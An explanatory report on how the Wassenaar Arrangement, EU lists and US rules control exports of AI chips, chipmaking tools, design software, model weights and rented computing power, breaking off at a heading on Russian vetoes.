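# Multilateral Export Controls on AI Hardware and Technology

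## How the Wassenaar Arrangement restricts exports

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate their controls on exports of conventional weapons and dual-use items, which are civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and most European countries, but not China. Members agree on common control lists of items that need a government licence to export, and each applies the lists through its own law. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, the dual-use list covers advanced computers, certain types of semiconductor and the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon wafers. These are the main physical inputs to artificial intelligence, and Wassenaar is the forum where the states that supply them have discussed common limits.

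### Export controls and sanctions

An export control requires an exporter to obtain a licence before shipping. The secretariat of the Wassenaar Arrangement says export controls let governments review transfers of sensitive items, and that a licensing authority may consider the destination country, the security situation in its region, the sensitivity of the item, the end-user's credentials and the stated end-use. The authority can refuse a licence, but probably doesn't for most goods and buyers. According to teaching material from the EUNPDC, a European consortium of non-proliferation institutes, states still regard trade in arms and dual-use items as legitimate and promote it to support their defence industries and foreign policy.

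Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) wrote in 2026 that export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve shared security aims, while a trade sanction applies to one state or end-user and seeks a specific change in its behaviour. For example, a licence requirement for every foreign sale of a certain laser is an export control, even if the authority approves the sale to one country and refuses it to another. A ban on selling any electronics to one government until it withdraws its troops is a sanction.

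Bromley and Maletta concede that the goals of the two tools have blurred in some cases, and much of the dispute over AI hardware concerns measures that fall between them. A country-neutral control depends on the item and its risks and names no target state. A targeted control applies to named states, or to companies based in them, though it still operates through licences. Since 2018, the United States has placed targeted controls on advanced semiconductors for China.

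### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Western governments set up Wassenaar's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), in 1949 with the open aim of keeping strategic goods from the Soviet Union and its allies. The National Academies, in *Finding Common Ground* (1991), connected this policy with NATO's decision in the early 1950s to rely on better technology than its adversaries had. An alliance that relies on a technical lead has reason to control sales of the technology behind it, including civilian technology with military uses.

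CoCom had no treaty behind it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* describes it as a gentlemen's understanding among the NATO allies except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It eventually had 17 members and a secretariat of about 30 people in an annex of the US embassy in Paris, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Although CoCom was informal, an export to a country behind the Iron Curtain needed every member's agreement. If a French company wanted to sell a controlled computer to Poland, any other CoCom government could stop the sale. The United States used this veto most often.

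The rule lost its basis when the Soviet bloc dissolved. CoCom's 17 members agreed on 16 November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. According to the official history reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), they did so because an East-West focus was no longer an appropriate basis for export controls. They kept using the CoCom lists nationally while they negotiated a successor. In September 1995 they brought Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia into the talks, so several of CoCom's former targets helped write the new rules.

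Negotiators agreed on the arrangement in December 1995 in Wassenaar, a suburb of The Hague. The first plenary meeting, in Vienna in April 1996, broke off because members could not agree on every issue. The 33 founding members resumed in July, settled the founding document and put the new lists into effect on 1 November 1996. Nine more states have since joined, most recently India at the end of 2017. An applicant must produce or export arms or industrial equipment, adhere to the main non-proliferation agreements, run effective export controls and win the consent of every existing member.

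### Purpose and national discretion

The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, the "Initial Elements", is intended to promote transparency and greater responsibility in transfers of arms and dual-use items, "thus preventing destabilising accumulations" (*Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements*, 2011). These accumulations are build-ups of weapons that could harm regional or international security. The Arrangement covers dual-use items because a state can use them to develop or improve its own weapons. Members undertake to use their national policies to try to keep their exports from contributing to such military capabilities.

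Unlike CoCom, the Wassenaar Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". It is also not to impede genuine civil transactions or interfere with a state's right to acquire legitimate means of self-defence. However, members also declare that they intend to cooperate in keeping sensitive items from military end-uses where a state's behaviour becomes "a cause for serious concern". The Arrangement therefore has no standing list of target countries, but members may conclude that a particular country is dangerous and act on that conclusion, so both supporters and opponents of targeted controls can cite the text.

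The second provision is national discretion, which makes the decision to allow or deny the transfer of a listed item "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". For many dual-use items, a member that refuses a licence must tell the others, but they may still approve a similar sale.

Wassenaar members cannot veto each other's individual sales, as CoCom members could, but each member still seems able to keep an item off the common control list. NTI's profile gives the absence of a veto over list revisions as one of the differences from CoCom, but this is hard to reconcile with the Initial Elements, under which members take all decisions by consensus.

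### The two lists and the criteria for listing

The Munitions List has 22 categories of equipment specially designed for military use, from tanks and warships to ammunition, along with related software and technology. The List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies is far larger, with more than 1,000 items in nine categories. Categories 3 (electronics) and 4 (computers) matter most for AI; the others range from special materials and lasers to marine equipment. Members have placed some dual-use items on a Sensitive List, and a subset of those on a Very Sensitive List for items essential to the most advanced conventional military capabilities. Exports of items in the higher tiers are subject to more reporting and closer scrutiny, but are not banned.

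Members have published the test for putting a dual-use item on the list. They adopted it in 1994, while still negotiating the Arrangement, and amended it in 2004 and 2005; it appears in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Best Practice Documents* (2018). The item must be a major or key element in a country's own development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. Members should then assess it on four further points:

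- foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer could get an equivalent from a supplier outside the participating states;
- whether governments can control its export effectively;
- whether a clear and objective specification of the item is possible;
- whether another export control regime already covers it.

The first two criteria concern whether a control would work. If a factory in a non-member state sells an equivalent machine, a licensing rule mostly moves the order to that factory. Something small and cheap that thousands of shops stock, or a program that anyone can download, is very hard to license. The specification must be clear because exporters and customs officers have to be able to tell whether a product is on the list. Entries therefore tend to rest on measurable properties with a threshold, such as a speed or a resolution. This suits machines better than software whose military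 value depends on how someone uses it.

Samuel Evans (2009) argued in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* that international cooperation on technology controls assumes governments can know whom to direct controls against, control the transfer of technology across borders, and define the items. Wassenaar's listing criteria deal with transfer and definition but do not specify whom the controls are directed against, as one would expect of a body that says it has no target.

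The last criterion exists because Wassenaar is one of four such regimes, all informal groups of supplier states that work by consensus. Items that another regime already controls should not normally go on the Wassenaar list as well. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, covers nuclear equipment, materials and technology. The Australia Group, formed in 1985, covers exports that could help to make chemical or biological weapons. Its members are 42 countries and the European Union, and they too keep sovereign control over licensing, as the chair of the Australia Group (2026) restated in June. The Missile Technology Control Regime, formed in 1987, covers missiles and uncrewed aircraft able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and related dual-use items.

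### How an entry becomes law

Changes to the control lists begin in the Experts Group, where officials from the member states review technical proposals and prepare recommendations. A separate General Working Group handles policy, and licensing and enforcement officers meet once a year to compare practices. All 42 states make the decisions in the plenary, which normally meets each December in Vienna. Its chair rotates annually, and its deliberations are confidential.

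The plenary decides by consensus, so a single objection can keep a proposal off the list, and Russia has repeatedly blocked proposals this way in recent years. The yearly schedule also slows changes to the lists. When the pandemic forced members to cancel their 2020 meetings, the 2019 lists stayed in force.

Many of the changes the plenary agrees on are minor. At the December 2025 meeting, members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they now consider to have no military significance.

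An agreed entry does not legally bind companies until a government writes it into national law, and the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page says the date may vary by member. The European Union maintains one dual-use list for all its member states. The European Commission announced the update reflecting the 2025 decisions in September 2026, about nine months after the plenary (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). In the UK government's *UK Export Control List 2025* (2025), a letter code beneath an entry shows its origin: W for Wassenaar, WS and WVS for its two sensitive lists, and other letters for the other regimes.

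Governments do not always implement agreed controls promptly. In December 2013 the plenary agreed to control surveillance and hacking tools. The US Commerce Department did not propose rules for these controls until May 2015, and by March 2016 the US government had come to accept that members needed to renegotiate the text. Under a broader reservation, recorded in a footnote to the 2011 edition of the Initial Elements, Russia and Ukraine treat the dual-use list as a reference list that helps in selecting goods to control.

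The lists also influence countries outside the membership. György Molnár, who heads the Wassenaar secretariat, told the parties to the Arms Trade Treaty in August that the lists are a public good open to all countries (Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*). China's Ministry of Justice said in 2024 that some of the items China controls, including uncrewed aircraft, come from the Wassenaar list.

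### One export, from classification to licence

Suppose a company in a member state makes machines for inspecting silicon wafers, and a chip factory in a country outside the Arrangement orders one. The company's engineers first classify the machine by comparing its specifications with the entries in the national control list. If the machine meets the parameters of an entry, the company needs a licence to export it. A slightly less precise model might fall below the threshold and not need a licence.

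The company then screens the use and the customer. Members have published a list of warning signs for this purpose. Examples include a machine that seems too capable for the stated application, a buyer who declines routine installation and training or offers full payment in advance, and a supposedly civilian end-user with any connection to the armed forces or a military research body. One of these signs does not bar the sale, but it is a reason to investigate further and perhaps to call the licensing authority.

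Under a statement that members adopted in 2003, even an unlisted dual-use item needs authorisation if its destination is under a binding arms embargo and the authorities have told the exporter that the item may have a military end-use. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it.

If the machine is on the list, the company needs either a general or an individual export licence. Many governments issue general licences that allow unlimited exports of certain listed items to a group of countries, mainly on the condition that the exporter keeps records. If no general licence covers the sale, the company applies for an individual licence for specified goods and a named end-user.

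Wassenaar members recommend the strictest licensing practice for items on the Very Sensitive List. Under this practice, the licensing authority decides each case using documents that identify the item, applicant, purchaser, end-user and end-use. Government agencies consult one another and consider whether the quantity and technical level fit the stated purpose. If the recipient country consents, officials may visit the end-user before deciding. They may also attach conditions, such as a signed end-user statement, a promise not to re-export without permission, or proof of delivery. Before shipping, the company checks that the goods and quantities match the licence.

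Members describe these practices as a combination of what various governments do, and acknowledge that not every government follows all of them. Two members can therefore examine near-identical applications with different degrees of care and reach different decisions without either breaking the Arrangement's rules.

### ASML's sale to SMIC

The best-known test of national discretion in chipmaking involved ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which chipmakers use to produce the most advanced circuits. In April 2018 a Chinese customer ordered one. ASML has never named the buyer, but Nikkei identified it as Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest chipmaker, according to Silicon UK's *US ‘Pressured’ Netherlands To Block China Chip Equipment Sale*. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed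 a licence, and the Dutch government granted one. Until the licence expired, ASML could legally have shipped the machine to a buyer that the United States considered a security risk, even though all the members had agreed to control such machines.

Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020, gives the fullest account of what followed. US officials first looked for a way to block the sale directly. At the time, they could require a US licence for many high-tech foreign products if US-made components made up more than 25 per cent of the value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and, according to one source, found it fell short of that threshold.

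Only diplomacy remained, so US officials held at least four rounds of talks with their Dutch counterparts. During a visit to the Netherlands in June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. On 18 July, when Rutte visited the White House, US officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might gain from the technology.

The licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch government granted no new one during the eight weeks when it would normally have considered a renewal, and the $150 million machine stayed in the Netherlands. Reuters concluded that the pressure appeared to have worked. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but the account of the lobbying comes largely from unnamed officials. The Dutch government never confirmed its motive, and a foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that it has sovereign discretion over dual-use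 licences. The expiry is better documented, since Reuters found it in a public Dutch database.

Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) attributes the lack of EUV sales to China to US rules imposed in 2019. But according to Reuters' account, which is more detailed and closer to the events, no US rule covered the machine. The Dutch trade journalist Paul van Gerven also wrote at the time, in *ASML forced to put Chinese EUV order on hold after US pressure*, that Washington had no formal means of forcing ASML to stop, though it could appeal to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Such an appeal would still have relied on persuasion, since no Wassenaar body can overrule a national licence.

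Persuasion had worked less well before. In the mid to late 1990s, according to American Machinist's *Wassenaar Failure*, US authorities denied nearly half of the licence applications to sell machine tools to Chinese end-users, while European applications succeeded almost every time. Chinese buyers still got their machines, and US toolmakers became known as unreliable suppliers. The magazine serves the US industry that lost those orders, so its figures warrant some caution, but the rules do permit such differences between members. Persuasion succeeded in the Dutch case under conditions that rarely occur together: one company in one country made the machine, no foreign competitor could take over the order, and the United States was willing to press a close ally at the level of the prime minister.

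### What the Arrangement lacks

Members describe their decisions as politically binding, meaning that a government that ignores one breaks a promise but not the law. The arrangement is not a treaty, and no court or tribunal hears complaints.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compared the Wassenaar Arrangement with several other security agreements and found that its members regularly exchange information and coordinate policy, but that it has no formal powers of inspection or enforcement. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear facilities and report what it finds to the UN Security Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one member can request a challenge inspection of another. The inspected state cannot refuse, and the inspection can start within 12 hours of notification. Wassenaar members learn about each other's exports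 mainly from what each government chooses or agrees to report.

National courts and authorities can penalize companies that evade controls, but the Arrangement cannot sanction a member state that licenses exports recklessly or never enforces its control list. By contrast, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 after finding that the country had kept using chemical weapons.

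The Arrangement also has no procedure for expelling a member. Russia has obstructed updates to the lists and, according to Wasil and colleagues, exports parts for weapons manufacturing to North Korea. They judged its removal unfeasible even if many members wanted it, because the decision would need consensus and some countries would object. On the ordinary meaning of consensus, Russia could also object to its own removal.

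## Which AI chips, chipmaking tools and software are controlled

The agreed Wassenaar list has not kept up with AI hardware. It covers the machines that print the smallest circuits and some of the software for designing chips, but its limit for computers is based on a kind of arithmetic that AI systems rarely need. The limits that cover AI chips are in US rules and the EU's dual-use list. None of the three now covers model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

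Entry numbers in the EU control list generally show whether Wassenaar has agreed an item. In the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which replaced the whole list that November, entry 3A001 belongs to category 3 (electronics). The letter A stands for equipment and components, B for production and test equipment, D for software and E for technology, meaning know-how. In these categories, a 0 after the letter generally marks an item that Wassenaar has agreed. A 5 marks the 500 series, which covers items that Wassenaar has not formally adopted but that EU states have committed to control. The United States uses a similar scheme, with 3A090 for AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them.

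| Layer | Agreed Wassenaar list | EU list | US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | An old entry for "neural network" circuits | Adds chips with a total processing performance of 6,000 or more | Add chips at 4,800 or more, and some less powerful but dense chips |
| Computers | Adjusted peak performance above 70 | Adds computers containing a listed chip | Add computers containing a listed chip |
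| Chipmaking tools | Extreme ultraviolet lithography and some other tools | Adds advanced immersion lithography, etching and deposition | Add similar tools, some older lithography machines and controls on end-use |
| Design software | Software for the newest transistor type | Same | Same |
| Model weights | No entry | No entry | No entry since November 2026 |
| Rented computing power | No entry | No entry | Licence for chips going to certain data centres |

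### Computers and adjusted peak performance

Wassenaar measures computers by adjusted peak performance (APP), the rate at which a machine adds and multiplies numbers stored with at least 64 bits. The exporter takes the processors one at a time. For each, the exporter counts the 64-bit operations it can complete in a clock cycle (FPO) and multiplies by the clock frequency (F), which gives a rate R in teraflops, or trillions of operations per second. Each rate then gets a weight W, which is 0.9 for a vector processor, a type built to calculate on long rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for any other. The sum is the APP:

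R = FPO × F

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

A computer needs a licence if its Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) exceeds 70 weighted teraflops. A machine with eight vector processors that each reach 10 teraflops has an APP of 8 × 10 × 0.9 = 72, so it needs a licence. With eight ordinary processors of the same speed, the weighting factor is 0.3 and the APP is 24, well below the limit.

This measure suits weather models and weapons simulations, which need high precision. AI developers mostly train and run models using numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Under the technical note in the European Commission's text, a processor that cannot calculate at 64 bits has a rate of zero. Any number of such chips would therefore have a combined APP of zero, no matter how large a model they could train. Many AI chips can do some 64-bit arithmetic, but the formula counts only that capacity.

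Two other agreed entries seem closer to the subject. One covers "neural network integrated circuits" and has no performance limit. The other covers "neural computers", defined as devices that mimic a neuron and can change the weights and number of their connections in hardware. Ordinary AI chips do this in software. The first entry, read literally, might cover every AI accelerator, but a note beside it in the EU list directs exporters of powerful processors to the newer entry, 3A501. 3A501 would be largely redundant if the older entry already covered these chips.

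The agreed list also covers equipment for linking computers so that they work as one, if each link carries more than 2 gigabytes per second in one direction. This entry exempts internal connections and ordinary network interfaces, so it probably does little to restrict AI clusters.

### How the United States measures chips

The US measure, total processing performance (TPP), counts the operations that AI chips spend most of their time on. In a multiply-accumulate operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. MacTOPS is the number of trillions of these operations that the chip can theoretically perform per second. The formula is:

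TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The 2 is there because manufacturers count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so an exporter can multiply the speed on the datasheet by the bit length. If a chip offers several precisions, the exporter uses the one that gives the highest result, and adds up all the processing units on the chip. Some datasheets list a higher speed for "sparse" data, in which the chip skips zeros. If a chip handles both sparse and dense data, the exporter uses the lower, dense figure.

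Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations makes speeds at different precisions comparable. A chip often runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so its total processing performance (TPP) is the same at both. Chipmakers could more easily avoid a limit on raw speed by quoting the speed of the slower mode.

The second US measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

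The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count toward the area. Without this test, a buyer could replace one large listed chip with several small ones, each below the TPP limit.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, set the main chip limits in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) divides the chips into two groups. The more tightly controlled group, 3A090.a, contains chips that meet either of these tests:

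- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

The second group, 3A090.b, contains less powerful chips that meet either of these:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips below 4,800 are exempt if their makers don't design or market them for data centres. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no new values for these limits among the main changes BIS made this November.

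### One chip above the limit and one below

Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip has a published dense speed of about 989 teraflops at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the 4,800 limit. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,824 ÷ 814 = 19.4. Either figure alone would put it in the stricter group.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It reaches about 148 teraflops at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit. Because this is still above 1,600, whether the chip needs a licence depends on its density. On a die of the same size, the density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the test for chips of this power starts. The H20 therefore meets neither test in the second group, but it would have needed a licence if it had been 2 per cent faster.

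Nvidia cut the H20's computing speed but kept its large die, which lowered its performance density and helped it stay under the export limits. Nvidia also kept the chip's fast memory, which neither TPP nor performance density counts. Memory speed matters a great deal when a trained model generates text, because the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly. The H20 was therefore more useful for running models than its TPP suggests. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China anyway.

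Nvidia had already adapted a chip to the first US rule, of October 2022. That rule controlled chips that reached both a performance limit and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, so the company sold China the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, BIS dropped the data-exchange test and introduced one based on performance density. A firm numerical limit makes it clear to exporters what they may sell, as Wassenaar's own listing criteria require, but it also lets chip designers build products that fall just below it.

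The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) added an entry, 3A090.c, for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. The entry covers memory whose bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

In January 2026 another rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set a higher threshold for licensing decisions on China and Macau. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second still need a licence, but if the applicant meets certain conditions, BIS reviews the application case by case instead of presuming denial. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. AMD rates the MI325X at about 1,307 teraflops at 16 bits, for a TPP of 20,912, and at 6,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. AMD launched that chip before the rule, so in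 this case BIS may have fitted the limit to the chip.

### "Super Intelligence" semiconductors

The newest US rule, published on 19 November 2026, uses the term "advanced Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors". This is a new name for advanced AI chips, not a new class of chip. An executive order replaced the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", according to a footnote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A chip does not have to run a superintelligent system, or any particular system, to qualify.

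The rule still takes its technical criteria from the old entries. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's new control on data centres covers items in 3A090, except high-bandwidth memory, and items in 4A090, along with some related products, software and technology. The H200 is therefore an SI semiconductor under this control, but the H20, based on its published figures, is not.

Chips are harder to classify for a factory that makes them to another company's design, because it may not know how fast the finished product will be. US rules presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are for data centres, unless the factory or the company packaging the chip can rebut that presumption. The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut it for chips from some designers, depending on where the designers or their parent companies are based.

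### Where the EU chip entry differs

The EU entry 3A501.a.16 uses the US formula but sets the limit at a TPP of 6,000 and has no density test. The H200 is above the limit in both systems, and the H20 is below it in both. Nvidia's older A100, which performs 312 teraflops at 16-bit precision, has a TPP of 4,992, so it meets the US definition but not the EU one. A small data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a die of 300 square millimetres would also meet only the US definition, because its density is 6.7.

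The 2025 EU text gives two examples of chips that meet the 6,000 limit, but the second is wrong. The first chip performs 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which works out to 6,000 (750 × 8). The second performs 300 teraflops at 16 bits, which comes to only 4,800 (300 × 16), the US limit. The drafters seem to have adapted the US example and updated only half of it. A 16-bit chip needs 375 teraflops to reach 6,000, so an exporter would be wise to rely on the formula.

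Another entry, 4A507, covers any computer, circuit board or component that contains a listed chip, so an exporter cannot avoid the limit by shipping H200s inside servers. The EU also lists boards with many programmable logic cells, which engineers can configure for AI and other tasks, and electronics that work near absolute zero, mainly for quantum computers. The 2025 version of 3A501 has no counterpart to the US entry for high-bandwidth memory.

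A further update took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a summary by a company that sells export compliance software, says the update expanded the list of integrated circuits in 3A501 and added rotary encoders and power switches. The Brussels Times described the new computing items as certain advanced chips, including some with one or more digital processing units, and electronic assemblies. Neither account gives performance limits, so the comparison with US rules above applies to the 2025 text and may need adjusting for this update.

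### Chipmaking tools

The agreed list works better for tools, partly because its lithography limits are based on physical properties that change slowly. Entry 3B001 covers lithography machines whose light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres. This includes ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which use 13.5-nanometre light. ASML needed a Dutch licence under this entry for its Chinese order in 2018.

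For longer wavelengths, the test is the smallest feature that the machine can print:

Minimum feature size = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and K represents how far the chipmaker can push the process. The agreed entry sets K at 0.35 and lists machines for which the formula gives 45 nanometres or less. ASML's immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer, use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35. For these machines the formula gives 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 = 50 nanometres, so the agreed list does not include them.

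The EU's own entry, 3B501, keeps the 45-nanometre limit but sets K at 0.25, which gives 35.7 nanometres for the same machine. To avoid controlling every immersion machine, the entry covers only machines that can also align a new pattern with an existing one to within 1.50 nanometres. Alignment matters because chipmakers without extreme ultraviolet machines print fine circuits by laying several coarser patterns over one another. The US rules of 2023 also cover machines with an alignment between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres in some circumstances.

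Most of 3B501 concerns the steps before and after lithography. It covers:

- machines that grow thin layers of silicon or silicon germanium below 685 °C, after cleaning the wafer in a separate chamber;
- etching machines that remove silicon germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon, a step in making the newest transistors;
- etching machines that combine pulsed radio-frequency power, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least 20 separately heated elements;
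- machines that deposit tungsten, cobalt, ruthenium and other materials in very narrow gaps;
- masks for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which carry the circuit pattern, and the membranes that protect them.

The agreed list already includes the blank plates for such masks. Other 500-series entries cover electron microscopes that can recover a chip's design and the software that turns their images into a circuit layout.

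These descriptions are much narrower than the lithography formula. An etching machine whose wafer holder had 19 heated elements would fall outside the third entry above, though a toolmaker might not be able to sell one. Narrow entries also become outdated quickly as factories adopt new materials. According to AEB, the 2026 update added equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for extreme ultraviolet lithography and masks, and for cleaning single wafers.

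US rules also restrict some exports based on how a tool will be used. An exporter that knows a tool is for a factory making advanced chips in China may need a licence even if the tool is below every technical limit. The EU entries are based on the machine itself and do not single out any country.

### Design software

Chip designers cannot lay out billions of transistors by hand, so they depend on a few specialised programs. The agreed entry 3D006 covers programs specially designed for chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the control electrode surrounds the channel that carries the current. To be covered, a program must either convert a description of the circuit's logic into the geometric layout that a factory uses, or optimise the chip's power use or timing. Another agreed entry covers software that corrects patterns for extreme ultraviolet masks.

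Design software is one of the few layers where all members have agreed on a control aimed at the newest chips. That control, 3D006, does not cover software designed only for chips of the H200 and H20's generation, because they use an older transistor type. The agreed list also omits the know-how for manufacturing gate-all-around chips, including the recipe for each process step. The EU controls that know-how through a 500-series entry, 3E505.

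### Why software is harder to list

Software can be copied at no cost and sent abroad without passing through customs, and the control lists exempt much of it. Under the General Software Note, most software entries do not apply to programs that the public can buy from stock and install without much help from the supplier, or to software "in the public domain", which broadly means that anyone may pass it on. A similar note exempts technology in the public domain and basic scientific research.

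These exemptions protect publishing and science, but they also let a developer exempt an AI program from the list's controls by releasing it publicly. The same applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some developers attach conditions to their models, such as a ban on certain uses, and it is debatable whether those models are still in the public domain as the lists define it.

Wassenaar's main experience with listing contested software comes from December 2013, when members added hacking tools in the hope of restricting sales of commercial spyware. They defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to evade a device's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and that also extracts data or makes the device run instructions from outside. They listed the systems and software that generate, command or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing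 it, but not the intrusion software itself. Listing that would have made an infected laptop a controlled export.

Security researchers saw that this description could cover their own work. Companies hire testers to break into their networks, and the testers use tools that generate and deliver intrusion software. A German researcher who finds a flaw in a Korean phone might send the manufacturer a working attack to prove it, and that file could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The manufacturer would then have to wait for a licence, and criminals who knew of the flaw could exploit it in the meantime. Many researchers and technology companies objected to the US proposal in 2015, and Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the licensing problem.

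Members narrowed the entries in December 2017. In the current wording, as the European Commission reproduces it, the technology controls do not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The software entry also excludes programs that only deliver updates and do so with the system owner's permission. Both changes exempt an activity rather than a type of code, because defenders and attackers may use identical code. National authorities keep the right to check that an exporter qualifies.

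### Model weights

A company can export a trained model by sending its weights as a file, and the recipient can then run the model on any suitable computer. Neither the agreed Wassenaar list nor the 2025 EU list has an entry for weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the US control list. It covered the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Open-weight models were exempt. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, a measure of the computing used to train a model rather than of its capabilities. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed 4E091.

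Even without a working entry, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. The models returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

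A developer reading the control list in early June would have had little reason to expect this, because the only entry for weights was one that BIS had said it would not enforce. US control of AI models therefore seems to depend more on what officials decide about a particular release than on published limits. The Wassenaar lists rely mainly on published limits.

### Renting computing power

A foreign company that cannot buy an H200 chip may be able to rent one. It can upload its data to a data centre in another country, train a model there and download the result. Because the chip stays in the data centre, the company receives a service and no listed item crosses a border to reach it.

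BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to US export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly held that no export took place when foreign users could run software on US servers but could not download it or receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. By the same logic, a developer that lets foreign customers query a model over the internet does not export the model's weights.

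The November 2026 rule narrows this gap by regulating chip exports to data centres that rent out computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that listed chips will go into a data centre that provides an aggregate TPP of more than 12,000,000 to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries abroad. An H200 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the measure as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on shipments.

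To prevent workarounds, the rule counts data centres together if they share resources and balance work as a unified whole. An operator that buys chips for permitted customers also needs a licence if it later rents them to restricted ones above the limit. Operators that already provide such services have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

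The limit probably still allows some renting. Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to a single data centre or a linked group, so a customer that rented 500 H200s from each of three unconnected operators might stay below it at every site. Training one large model across such sites would be slower and harder, but running many copies of a finished model would be much easier to divide. Enforcement also depends on what the exporter knows about a data centre's customers and their owners.

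Wassenaar has no equivalent. The EU regulation covers listed items that leave or pass through the EU, or that an EU broker helps deliver to a non-EU country. On its face, a data centre in Europe that rents out H200s without exporting any hardware, software or technology does none of these.

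## How members adopt controls that Russia blocks

Because Wassenaar decides by consensus, a government that proposes a new entry needs every other member to agree. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a late 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that adding a new technology can take up to three years. If one state still objects at the plenary, the list stays the same, and the sponsor can only try again later.

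### What Russia has blocked since 2022

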